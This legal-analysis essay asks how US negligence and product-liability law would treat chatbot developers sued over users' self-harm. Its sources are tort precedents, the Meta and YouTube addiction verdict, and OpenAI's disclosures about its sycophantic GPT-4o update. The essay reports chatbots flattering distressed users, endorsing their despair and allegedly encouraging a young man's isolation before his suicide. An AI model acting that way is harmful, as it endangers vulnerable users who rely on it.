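The best-known American decision on industry custom involved two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner could say that most of the trade was no better equipped, since only one line supplied its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews.

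In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He noted that a suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable.

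This is a serious problem for a developer whose only argument is that its rivals did the same. But Hand was writing about equipment that tug owners could already buy. His reasoning would help Clara if she complains that the developer didn't limit the length of a session, since a limit is simple to build. It would not help her much if she complains that the developer failed to invent a training method that keeps a model's behaviour steady over hundreds of messages. An industry can lag only in adopting something that is available, so *The T.J. Hooper* does not answer the argument that no fix was known.

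Courts still let juries hear about custom. An older California instruction, quoted in an appeal opinion on Justia, told jurors that custom "is relevant and ought to be considered" but "is not necessarily controlling". The current version says they may consider community customs or practices when deciding whether someone acted reasonably, and the California Court of Appeal approved its use in *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022).

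Industry custom can be evidence of reasonable care. If many firms have considered a precaution and rejected it, it may be more expensive or less useful than it looks to a lawyer after an accident. But falling below custom tends to hurt a defendant more than meeting it helps. A developer that omitted a safeguard all its rivals had would struggle to explain why.

New Mexico has a similar rule for strict liability. Its instruction, in Lexum's *13-1408. Strict liability; evidence*, sets the standard as what a reasonably prudent person with full knowledge of the risk would do, "whether such conduct is usually followed or not". Custom also cannot excuse a breach of a legal requirement, according to the notes to the state's instructions published by NMOneSource. If a statute required chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, a developer could not defend itself by showing that no chatbot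 did so.

California courts are more wary of industry custom in strict liability cases, but do not exclude it entirely. In *Kim v. Toyota*, a man was severely injured when his 2005 pickup truck left the road. He said the design was defective because Toyota sold electronic stability control only as an optional extra. Toyota told the jury that no manufacturer then fitted it as standard on pickups, according to PastPaperHero's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, a study aid for law students. The jury found no defect, and the California Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2018.

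According to the law firm Severson & Werson's summary of that decision, a manufacturer generally may not use industry custom to show that it acted reasonably or that its design was safe, because all manufacturers may be lagging. But custom may be admissible as evidence of an alternative design's cost and feasibility. So a chatbot developer could tell a California jury that no rival had solved the problem of long conversations, as evidence that it was hard to solve, but not as proof that its own chatbot was safe enough.

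Jurors may not keep those two uses apart, and in *Kim* nobody instructed them to. The case is also less favorable to developers in one respect, because Toyota was already selling the feature as an option. A developer that offers a safeguard only to business customers, or only to parents who find the right setting, cannot say that nobody knew how to build it.

### When a handful of firms set the custom

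Industry custom is most informative when many firms with different customers and costs independently adopt the same practice. But only a few companies build the leading chatbots, and each can see what the others release. If none of them transfers suicidal users to a trained person, they may all have found the idea unworkable, or it may equally be that none wanted to be the first to pay for it.

An industry standard would also be easier for the largest firm to meet than for a start-up. Goldman writes that "as the big dog, OpenAI essentially sets its own industry standard" and will therefore probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may fall short. White's praise of OpenAI in *Walters* also covered only factual errors. A company can lead its industry in reducing hallucinations and still be average, or worse, at handling someone in crisis.

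Goldman adds that any appeal to industry standards raises expensive factual disputes, starting with what counts as the industry. Clara's developer would like to be compared with other general-purpose chatbot developers. Her lawyers might prefer a comparison with crisis lines, which also serve people who say they want to die but have trained humans talk with them. The developer could fairly answer that it never offered to run a crisis line. But if it knows that many of its users treat the chatbot as one, the comparison becomes harder to dismiss.

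Goldman also asks whether a company should have adopted "new or niche innovations" that work better than the prevailing practice. In a small industry, one company's decision can affect the answer. If one of five developers introduces a break after several hours of conversation, a fifth of the industry has shown that it can be done. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the single tug line with radios similarly showed that tugs could carry them. Because developers update chatbots so often, evidence of what was customary in December 2025 may be nearly useless in judging an injury the following June.

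### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot developer was careless in this way. But in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed or operated their platforms. The plaintiff, named in court papers as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial.

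The case went to the jury only on negligence. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the product liability claims because she regarded social media platforms as services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which criticises her decision. She thought negligence "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology".

Meta and Google then asked Kuhl to end the case without a trial, arguing that any harm came from other users' posts and videos. She refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that features such as Instagram's infinite scroll and YouTube's autoplay had harmed her, and Kuhl held that a jury should decide whether they had.

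The jurors answered seven questions about each company. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the first two asked whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five were about warnings:

- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way;
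- whether it knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger;
- whether it failed to warn adequately;
- whether "a reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned or given instructions on safe use;
- whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm.

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and to every question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). It had deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026). The Daily Journal reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on the negligence questions; California requires nine votes out of twelve in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, having found malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

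None of the questions on the verdict form concerned what other platforms did. They referred to a reasonable designer, and California's model jury instruction on careless product design, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), similarly refers to a "reasonably careful" one. Such designers may be rare in their industry. Several platforms used endless scrolling, and the jury still found Meta liable. But the verdict form gives no reasons, so it doesn't show how the jurors weighed any evidence about industry custom.

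Common practice had helped K.G.M. at an earlier stage. When TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged her expert, Kuhl ruled that testimony about features TikTok shared with other platforms was directly relevant to whether those features caused this kind of harm. Similarly, if several chatbot companies train their models on human ratings in much the same way, research showing that one company's model flatters distressed users may become evidence against the others.

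On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused both companies' requests to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her finding that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" of the harms to minors from its design features.

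By mid-July both companies had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second test case ended without a verdict, so it did not show whether another jury would agree. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled after the trial began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

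### What carries over to chatbots

The verdict shows that a company can persuade a California court that its platform is a service, as OpenAI hopes to, and still lose in front of a jury. It does not bind Judge Schulman, who is handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, or any other judge.

The treatment of warnings also carries over fairly well to chatbot cases. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl replied that K.G.M. was not asking for warnings hidden in the terms, and that her expert wanted them to be "large" and "prominently placed". OpenAI relies on its terms of use in *Raine*, and a court may give the same answer. In *Walters*, OpenAI did show a notice on the screen, but it was about accuracy.

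Plaintiffs may get causation to a jury more easily than developers hope. In *K.G.M.*, the question was whether design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only one. Kuhl agreed with Google that causation was "undeniably complex" and treated that as a reason to have a trial. OpenAI's evidence that Adam Raine had been at risk for years could still persuade jurors, but it may not keep the case from reaching them.

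The separation of design from content is much harder to apply to chatbots. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Kuhl's finding that Meta's features caused harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". A scrolling feed works the same way whatever it contains. The main complaint against a chatbot is often about its words, and a jury told to ignore them would have little to consider except matters such as age checks and session length. But the content Kuhl kept out of the case came from other users. If a court decides that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's replies, it will have less reason to tell jurors to disregard them.

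The platforms also had a weaker argument than a chatbot developer would have that no fix was known. A company can turn off autoplay or endless scrolling with ordinary engineering, even if it loses advertising revenue. Removing sycophancy from a language model is a research problem, so a developer facing a complaint about it could accept everything in *The T.J. Hooper* and still argue that there was no known fix it had failed to adopt.

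## Must the claimant show that a safer chatbot was possible?

It depends on the state. In Texas, a claimant alleging a design defect must prove that a safer design was feasible. In California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, a claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the developer must then justify the design. If a developer says that nobody knew how to remove sycophancy from a language model, and the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer would win on that point in Texas but could lose in California.

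Developers' lawyers think this issue helps their clients. Kerschner and colleagues' Mondaq article lists feasible alternative design among the traditional requirements that still limit claims over chatbots.

These rules matter only if a court treats the chatbot, or some part of it, as a product. Under the feature-by-feature approach that Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes, the claimant has to name the features at fault, which naturally raises the question of what the developer should have built instead.

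### States where the claimant must propose a better design

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design defect claim depends on whether the maker left out a reasonable alternative design. This means a safer design that was feasible at the relevant time, at acceptable cost, and would have reduced the harm.

Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the rule, modelled it on Learned Hand's formula for negligence (*Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, 2009). The claimant must show that the maker could have taken a precaution at acceptable cost and that its absence caused the injury. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many judges were attached to the language of strict liability. In states that follow section 2(b), strict liability for design is therefore close to negligence.

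According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the official comments require the claimant to show a practical and technologically feasible alternative, but not to build a prototype. The alternative need not have been on sale if an expert testifies that the maker could reasonably have adopted it. But a jury must judge the alternative's overall safety, not only whether it would have prevented the claimant's accident. A safeguard that would have protected Clara, the hypothetical user who injured herself after a three-week conversation, would still fail this test if it put more people in danger than it protected.

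The rule was controversial from the start. The law firm Bradley (2014) quotes one critic who wrote that it "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law". Critics also thought it unfair to make injured people supply technical proof. Twerski and Henderson reply that without the requirement, a jury could hold a company liable simply because its product had hurt someone, even if nobody could have made it safer at a sensible price.

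Twerski and Henderson surveyed the case law up to early 2009 and counted 25 states whose courts fairly clearly support section 2(b). They add that even where judges say they reject the rule, claimants rarely reach a jury without evidence of a better design. For example, Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in 1997, but the claimant in that case had already proved several alternatives. Twerski and Henderson were judging their own work, and they conclude that "we got it right the first time". But they went through the states one by one, and a claimant's lawyer would be unwise to ignore the pattern.

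Texas has a similar requirement by statute, in its *Civil Practice and Remedies Code, Chapter 82*. The claimant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that there was a "safer alternative design". That design would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, using "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge".

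Claimants probably cannot avoid this requirement by pleading negligence, because the statute's definition of a products liability action includes negligence. But the words "reasonably achievable" make the requirement somewhat easier to meet. Clara's expert could argue that a training method was achievable in June 2025 even if nobody had finished developing it.

The relevant date is hard to identify for chatbots. A pickup truck leaves its maker's control when it goes to the dealer, whereas a chatbot running on the developer's own computers arguably never does. A court would have to choose a date, and the day of the conversation seems the most natural. That would favour claimants, because the developer could not rely on what its engineers knew at launch if they had since learned more.

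New Jersey has a separate state-of-the-art defence, which applies when the technology of the time could not have prevented the harm. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, this defence, "if proven, ends the case". If a safer design was technically possible, the jury must still decide whether that design was reasonable and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. A developer that loses on whether a safer design was possible can therefore still argue about its cost.

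### How California makes the maker justify its design

In August 1970 Ray Barker, who had had little instruction, was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine similar to a large forklift, on a sloping building site. When a load of lumber seemed to tip, other workers shouted to him to jump, and a falling piece hit him as he scrambled away. At trial, his experts said that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts, among other things. The manufacturer's experts answered that no comparable loader had outriggers and that seat belts would have kept an operator from escaping. The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

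In the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the justices overturned that verdict because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of a defect. They set out the two tests that the Raines now plead, and a claimant can win under either:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, the claimant proves that the product fell short of ordinary expectations of safety in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
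- Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, the claimant proves that the design caused the injury. The design is then defective unless the maker proves that its benefits outweigh its risks.

For the second test, the justices listed five factors that a jury may consider: how serious the danger was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. They put the burden of proof on the maker because feasibility and cost are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That reason applies at least as well to a chatbot, since the developer holds the model, the test results and the records of other users' conversations, while Clara has at most her own transcript.

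Feasibility is only one of the five factors under *Barker*, so "no known fix" is not a complete defense. A jury could in theory accept that nobody knew how to build a safer chatbot and still decide that this one did more harm than good, though that seems unlikely for a general-purpose chatbot that many people find useful. A developer that proves no safer design was possible should usually win in California too, but the burden of proof is on the developer, so an undecided jury should find for the claimant.

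Reasonable care does not protect the developer under this test either. The justices wrote that a careful manufacturer can still be liable if a jury concludes "upon hindsight" that the design is unsafe. Hindsight probably helps a claimant more when the danger was discovered late than when the remedy was, because a jury weighing feasibility will want to know whether anyone could have built the remedy in time.

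California's rule is unusually generous to claimants. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court also allowed claimants to use either of two tests, but it kept the burden of proof on them under both.

Even in California, the claimant cannot entirely avoid describing a better chatbot, because she has to prove causation. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that a defect is not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened anyway. The developer will say that Clara would have hurt herself whatever the chatbot replied. To answer that, her lawyers need to say what a properly designed chatbot would have done that night.

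### When ordinary expectations are enough

The consumer-expectations test is more attractive to claimants because the limits of technology are irrelevant under it. In *Soule*, the justices held that a maker cannot defend itself under this test with expert evidence about the design's relative risks and benefits. If an ordinary user would not expect a chatbot to endorse her despair, it does not matter whether anyone knew how to prevent it from doing so. The harder part for claimants is persuading a judge that the test applies.

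Terri Soule badly broke her ankles when another car hit her Camaro. She said a wheel had come loose and crushed the floor against her feet. The jury awarded her $1.65 million, and the Supreme Court let the award stand, but it held that the trial judge should not have given the jury the consumer-expectations test, because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision. The test is for cases where everyday experience shows that a product fell below "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions", as when a car explodes at a stoplight.

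The justices discussed several earlier cases. In one, a bus passenger who fell on a sharp turn needed no expert to testify that there should have been something to hold on to. In another, a spring-loaded plate at a loading dock flew apart and injured a worker. Few jurors know anything about loading docks, but the appeal court thought they could reasonably say, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

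Clara's lawyers would want to compare her case to the loading dock. People don't need to know how a language model works to think that it should not tell a suicidal woman that nothing will get better. This argument is strongest for a single shocking reply. It is weaker for a gradual process, because ordinary users may have no settled idea of how a chatbot should behave over months of conversation. *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025, alleges such a process. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the suit claims that over several months ChatGPT encouraged Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had started using it for homework, to isolate himself from other people before he killed himself.

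Developers can also cite a recent precedent. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob inside her new Tesla Model X and the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. She chose to rely only on the consumer-expectations test. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but ended the case because she had used the wrong test.

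The California Court of Appeal agreed in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). It doubted that drivers share any assumptions about how a car should protect against a toddler, especially a car with unfamiliar safety features such as an optional PIN. Harcourt had also failed to identify a common safety feature that the car lacked. The court did not think it was enough that she hadn't expected to be hurt, because people hardly ever expect a product to hurt them, and that reasoning would make every product defective.

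A chatbot developer can use nearly all of this. Its product is new and complicated, most users know little about its safeguards, and a conversation of many hundreds of messages is arguably not typical use. It will also argue, as OpenAI does in *Raine*, that the injured person misused the product.

But the comparison is imperfect. The Model X responded as any car would when a toddler pressed the accelerator, whereas Clara was using the chatbot in the ordinary way, by typing messages to it. A court could reasonably see the reply she received as a product failure, closer to the case of the exploding car than to that of the toddler at the wheel.

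Users may also come to expect less safety from chatbots as more people read about chatbots and suicide, and a developer could then argue that nobody expects these products to be safe. The justices in *Barker* did not want a product's poor reputation to protect its maker, which is one reason a California claimant can win under the risk-utility test even if the product was as safe as consumers expected. After *Harcourt*, a claimant who omits the risk-utility test is taking a large risk.

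### What the claimant could propose instead

Barker's experts did not settle on one improvement to the loader, and a chatbot claimant need not settle on one either. In a state like Texas, she must prove for at least one proposal that it was feasible at the time, that it would have reduced the risk of her own injury, and that it would not have made the chatbot much less useful. In California, the same proposals help her prove causation and answer the developer's evidence. They differ a good deal in what is hard to prove. (Which of them actually worked, and from what date, is a separate matter.)

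- Different training. She must show that a method for keeping replies safe over a very long conversation existed or was within reach, and that it would not have made the model worse in other ways. This is the hardest proposal to prove feasible. It becomes much easier if an earlier version of the same model behaved better, as with the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025.
- A separate crisis filter. She must prove that it would have flagged her messages without too many false alarms, and that whatever followed the flag would have helped.
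- Ending the conversation or handing it over. Software can obviously end a conversation, so the dispute would be about whether doing so leaves people in danger worse off. For a handover, she must show that the developer could have found enough trained people, at the right hours and in the right languages, at a tolerable cost.
- Session limits. Feasibility is easy here as well. The problem is causation, because a user who reaches a limit can open a new conversation. Clara could answer that this might itself have protected her, since OpenAI has said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges.
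- Memory off. Some chatbots carry information from one conversation into the next. A claimant must prove that this feature was on and that the stored information contributed to the harmful replies. It would do nothing for Clara, who stayed in one conversation throughout.
- A less human-like manner. A developer can change a chatbot's tone through its standing instructions, so the claimant's main task is to prove that the manner contributed to the injury separately from what the chatbot told her. She would probably need a psychologist as an expert witness.
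- Age checks. A claimant who was a minor must prove that the check would have identified him as one, and that what happened next would have protected him. Age checks are irrelevant to adults such as Clara and Shamblin.
- Later release. The claimants in the coordinated cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review. But a delay is not a design. They would have to show what the extra testing would have found and what OpenAI could then have changed, which leads back to one of the other proposals.

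The cheapest and simplest proposals tend to raise the hardest questions about causation. A session limit was clearly within the technology of 2025, but it is far from certain that one would have kept Clara from injuring herself. Better training would have addressed the harmful reply directly, but the developer can say with some justification that nobody knew how to do it.

### A worked example: what should happen after a flag?

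The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 involve a person in real danger. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 conversations with real danger | 1,350 | 150 |
| 998,500 other conversations | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The filter flags 11,335 conversations, and only about 12% of them involve real danger. Whether it is good enough depends on what the developer does with a flagged conversation, but a developer could present the false alarms as proof that the filter does not work.

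Suppose a flag brings up a message with a helpline number. The 9,985 people who did not need it lose a few seconds each. If the message prevents an injury for one in every hundred people in danger who see it, it prevents 13 or 14 injuries, with about 740 unnecessary messages for each injury prevented. Very few jurors would think that too many. The claimant should be able to show that this design was reasonable even in Texas, where she carries the burden of proof.

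Now suppose that a flag locks the user out for a day. The 9,985 people wrongly flagged lose a service they may need for work, and some of them will be nurses or novelists who write about suicide for good reasons. The 1,350 people in danger lose it too. If the lockout prevents an injury for two in a hundred of them, but losing the conversation leads another three in a hundred to hurt themselves, the supposedly safer design prevents 27 injuries and causes about 40. If the two rates were reversed, it would prevent about 13 more injuries than it caused.

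If neither side has good evidence about which rate is higher, the burden of proof matters a great deal. In Texas, a claimant who proposes a lockout loses if the jury cannot tell whether it would have made people safer. Under *Barker*, the same uncertainty counts against the developer, which must prove that its design was worth the risk. The burden matters much less for the helpline message, because the balance of risks and benefits is clear.

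Claimants who propose a helpline message as the safer design face a different problem. A developer can concede that the message is cheap and easy to build, then argue that one more would have changed nothing. Clara saw a crisis number on the first evening and injured herself three weeks later, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

A middle course is to have a trained person review each flagged conversation. At five minutes each, the 11,335 flags would take about 945 hours. At $40 an hour, the reviews would cost roughly $38,000, which is under four cents per conversation screened and $28 for each person in real danger whom the filter caught. The true cost would be higher, since the developer would also need managers and night shifts, and some users would object to strangers reading their messages. Even so, it would be hard to argue that expense alone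 made review impossible.

The developer also doesn't have to respond to every flag the same way. It could show a message after the first and bring in a person after the fifth, so most people flagged by mistake would see only a message. And the filter has to work for the particular claimant. In this example it misses 150 people in danger, and if Clara would have been one of them, it doesn't help her case. Her lawyers can check by running it on her transcript.

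### Can anyone trace a reply to a design choice?

A developer might object that asking whether a safer chatbot was possible assumes that somebody designed the behaviour, when no engineer decided that the chatbot should endorse Clara's despair. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues more generally that the more independently an AI system operates, the harder it becomes to see the human choices behind what it does. The paper is mainly about AI agents that carry out long tasks alone, but a chatbot developer can make the same point. It proposes that courts treat what they can observe about a system, including its safety architecture, as evidence of how much care its makers took.

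The court in *Barker* noted that under the consumer-expectations test, claimants can often prove a design defect by circumstantial evidence even when nobody can identify the specific fault. Soule's lawyers relied partly on crash tests, another Camaro accident and a comparison of the car's frame with the Ford Mustang's. The jury found that the Camaro had a defect without specifying what it was, and the award survived the appeal.

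Clara's lawyers could do the same with whole chatbots. They would write a set of long test conversations resembling hers, run each on both the version she used and a supposedly safer one, and count the dangerous replies. Because a chatbot's answers vary, they would need to run each conversation many times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her version gave a dangerous reply in 40 of 1,000 runs and the other version in 8. The safer version cut the rate by four-fifths, so it is reasonable to infer that it would have prevented about four in five of those replies. That satisfies a "more likely than not" standard for the reply, though not yet for the injury. Any alternative that more than halves the rate would meet the standard for the reply by the same reasoning.

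Some academic work supports judging AI systems by what they do. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that until researchers understand what causes models' behaviour, the useful question is how a reasonable person would interpret a model's words. She cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot had given customers, whatever the reason for the error. But no one was physically hurt in that case, and Rane is mostly advising researchers, not proposing a test for defects.

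A defendant can dispute a comparison based on measured behaviour. General Motors answered the Mustang evidence by saying that the Mustang's frame did not suit the Camaro and was not clearly safer in every kind of crash. A chatbot developer will say that the safer version is safer only because it refuses to discuss anything sad. So the tests need to measure both usefulness and danger, and they should cover people who are grieving or doing research as well as people in Clara's position.

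If no company had a version that behaved better in long conversations, an engineer can measure how dangerous the chatbot was but can't show by comparison that a better one was possible. A claimant who proposes only different training then has little evidence that it would have helped. If she instead proposes a filter or a session limit, an engineer can test the same model with and without it.

### Is "do not sell it to minors" a design?

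Several of the suits concern teenagers, and some people think companies should not offer these chatbots to children at all. When Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib, it opened by quoting a bereaved parent who blamed the loss on OpenAI being "allowed to talk to children". This implies that OpenAI should stop offering teenagers a chatbot, rather than offer them a safer one.

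American courts have been unwilling to accept that kind of alternative. Twerski and Henderson distinguish between whether a maker could have improved a product and whether anyone should sell that kind of product at all. They call liability for selling a kind of product at all "category liability" and say that American courts have never imposed it. Removing the alcohol from whiskey would make it safer, but it would no longer be whiskey. A New York court applied similar reasoning in 2008, when claimants argued that regular cigarettes were defective because "light" ones with less tar and nicotine were available. The court held that light cigarettes were not a substitute for regular ones. Courts generally leave it to legislatures to decide which kinds of product should be on the market.

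The official comments to section 2(b) leave a narrow exception for products so dangerous, and of so little use, that a court might call them defective even without a safer alternative. According to Twerski and Henderson, no court had used this exception to impose liability by early 2009. Iowa's highest court had refused to apply it to a trampoline. A general-purpose chatbot that helps teenagers with their homework is very unlikely to qualify. A companion app that encourages children to fall in love with it would be more likely to qualify, but its chances would still be low.

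Keeping a product from minors is narrower than banning it, since adults could still use it. But it changes who receives the product, not how it works. A claim that the developer should have kept minors out therefore looks more like a complaint about careless marketing, or about giving something dangerous to a person who should not have it, and such claims fall partly outside the Restatement's design rules. Under the Texas statute, a developer could also argue that a chatbot loses all its utility for a teenager who cannot use it.

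A claimant has a much better argument if she proposes a different version for minors. She could propose changing the product's software to check users' ages and send teenagers to a chatbot with tighter limits, no romantic role-play and alerts to parents. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the failure to check users' ages as a matter of design. The claimant can also run the test conversations that Clara's lawyers would use on both versions, to show that the restricted one would have been safer for a fifteen-year-old and still useful for homework.

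## What could developers have done, and when?

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October 2025 version of ChatGPT gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's mental health guidelines than the version released that August. Adam Raine had died in April, so to rely on this improvement, his parents would have to show that OpenAI could have achieved much of it about six months sooner. OpenAI's own publications supply many of the dates they would need, and studies comparing different companies' chatbots help supply the rest.

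### What was on record before April 2025

By 2025, researchers had linked sycophancy to the way developers train chatbots. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that found that training on human ratings makes models agreeable. It also cites a 2023 Associated Press story about a man whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill Queen Elizabeth II. So a developer could hardly claim in 2025 that there was no known case of a chatbot endorsing a dangerous belief. But a general tendency to agree and one notorious case would not have been enough to tell developers that long conversations would endanger suicidal teenagers.

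OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document from August 2024, addressed the specific danger more directly. It reported that during early testing some users had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for instance by writing "This is our last day together." These examples seemed harmless, but OpenAI wanted to investigate how such effects might develop "over longer periods of time". It added that a model that remembers details about its user could lead to over-reliance and dependence, and it promised to study this further.

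The Raines can say that OpenAI had identified emotional dependence as a risk eight months before Adam died. OpenAI can answer that the passage is about attachment, partly in connection with a new voice feature, and that attachment is a different danger from a chatbot discussing suicide methods. In the same document, OpenAI gave GPT-4o formal risk scores for cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy, but not for psychological harm. This suggests that OpenAI had well-developed ways to measure some dangers but had not yet built one for psychological harm.

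Self-harm was an older concern. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It can therefore argue only about when it learned that this training could become less effective.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The episode helps his parents mainly because OpenAI then disclosed how it had been testing its models. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked it. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A few expert testers thought the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway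 because users in a small trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had no routine check on whether each new version met that goal. Such a check consists of a set of prompts and a way of scoring the replies, and does not require a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI started adding one to its release process within days of the withdrawal.

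OpenAI could have prevented this particular failure by keeping the previous version of the model, which it could have done on any day it chose. It can reasonably reply that its existing tests had generally looked good, and it wrote that a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much. It can also reply that a test for sycophancy would not have made the model any less sycophantic, but such a test would have given it a reason to keep the previous version.

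After OpenAI published this account on 2 May 2025, developers across the industry could less plausibly claim to be surprised. Clara, the hypothetical claimant, injured herself the following month. By then, the developer of her chatbot could have read that an agreeable chatbot might reinforce negative emotions and urge impulsive actions, and that ratings from satisfied users would not reveal the problem.

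### What changed between August and October 2025

When OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, it also disclosed that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds. An engineer can change a threshold quickly, but lowering it produces more false alarms.

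OpenAI also said that a small team of trained people reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. It described no such review for users at risk of hurting themselves. Its stated reason for not referring those users to the police was their privacy, which may be a good reason but is not a limit of the technology.

Several product changes followed quickly. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and a system for sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before replying. It was testing that system by the end of September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company put an improved default model into use on 3 October.

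To measure the improvement, OpenAI estimated how often replies fell short in real conversations, had clinicians rate replies to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on more than a thousand difficult conversations in each area.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
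| Fall in poor replies in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 version and new version | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

Even if only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users are in danger, that is a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. At that size, 0.15% is 750,000 people a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that its estimates of how common these conversations are might change materially, because rare conversations are hard to detect and small differences in method can change the figures a lot.

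A "poor" reply is one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so some of the failures may have been minor. The clinicians' ratings are the most useful figures for the Raines because they compare the new model with GPT-4o and come from people outside the company's engineering staff. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but a 52% fall in undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, measured on 630 replies, is unlikely to be noise.

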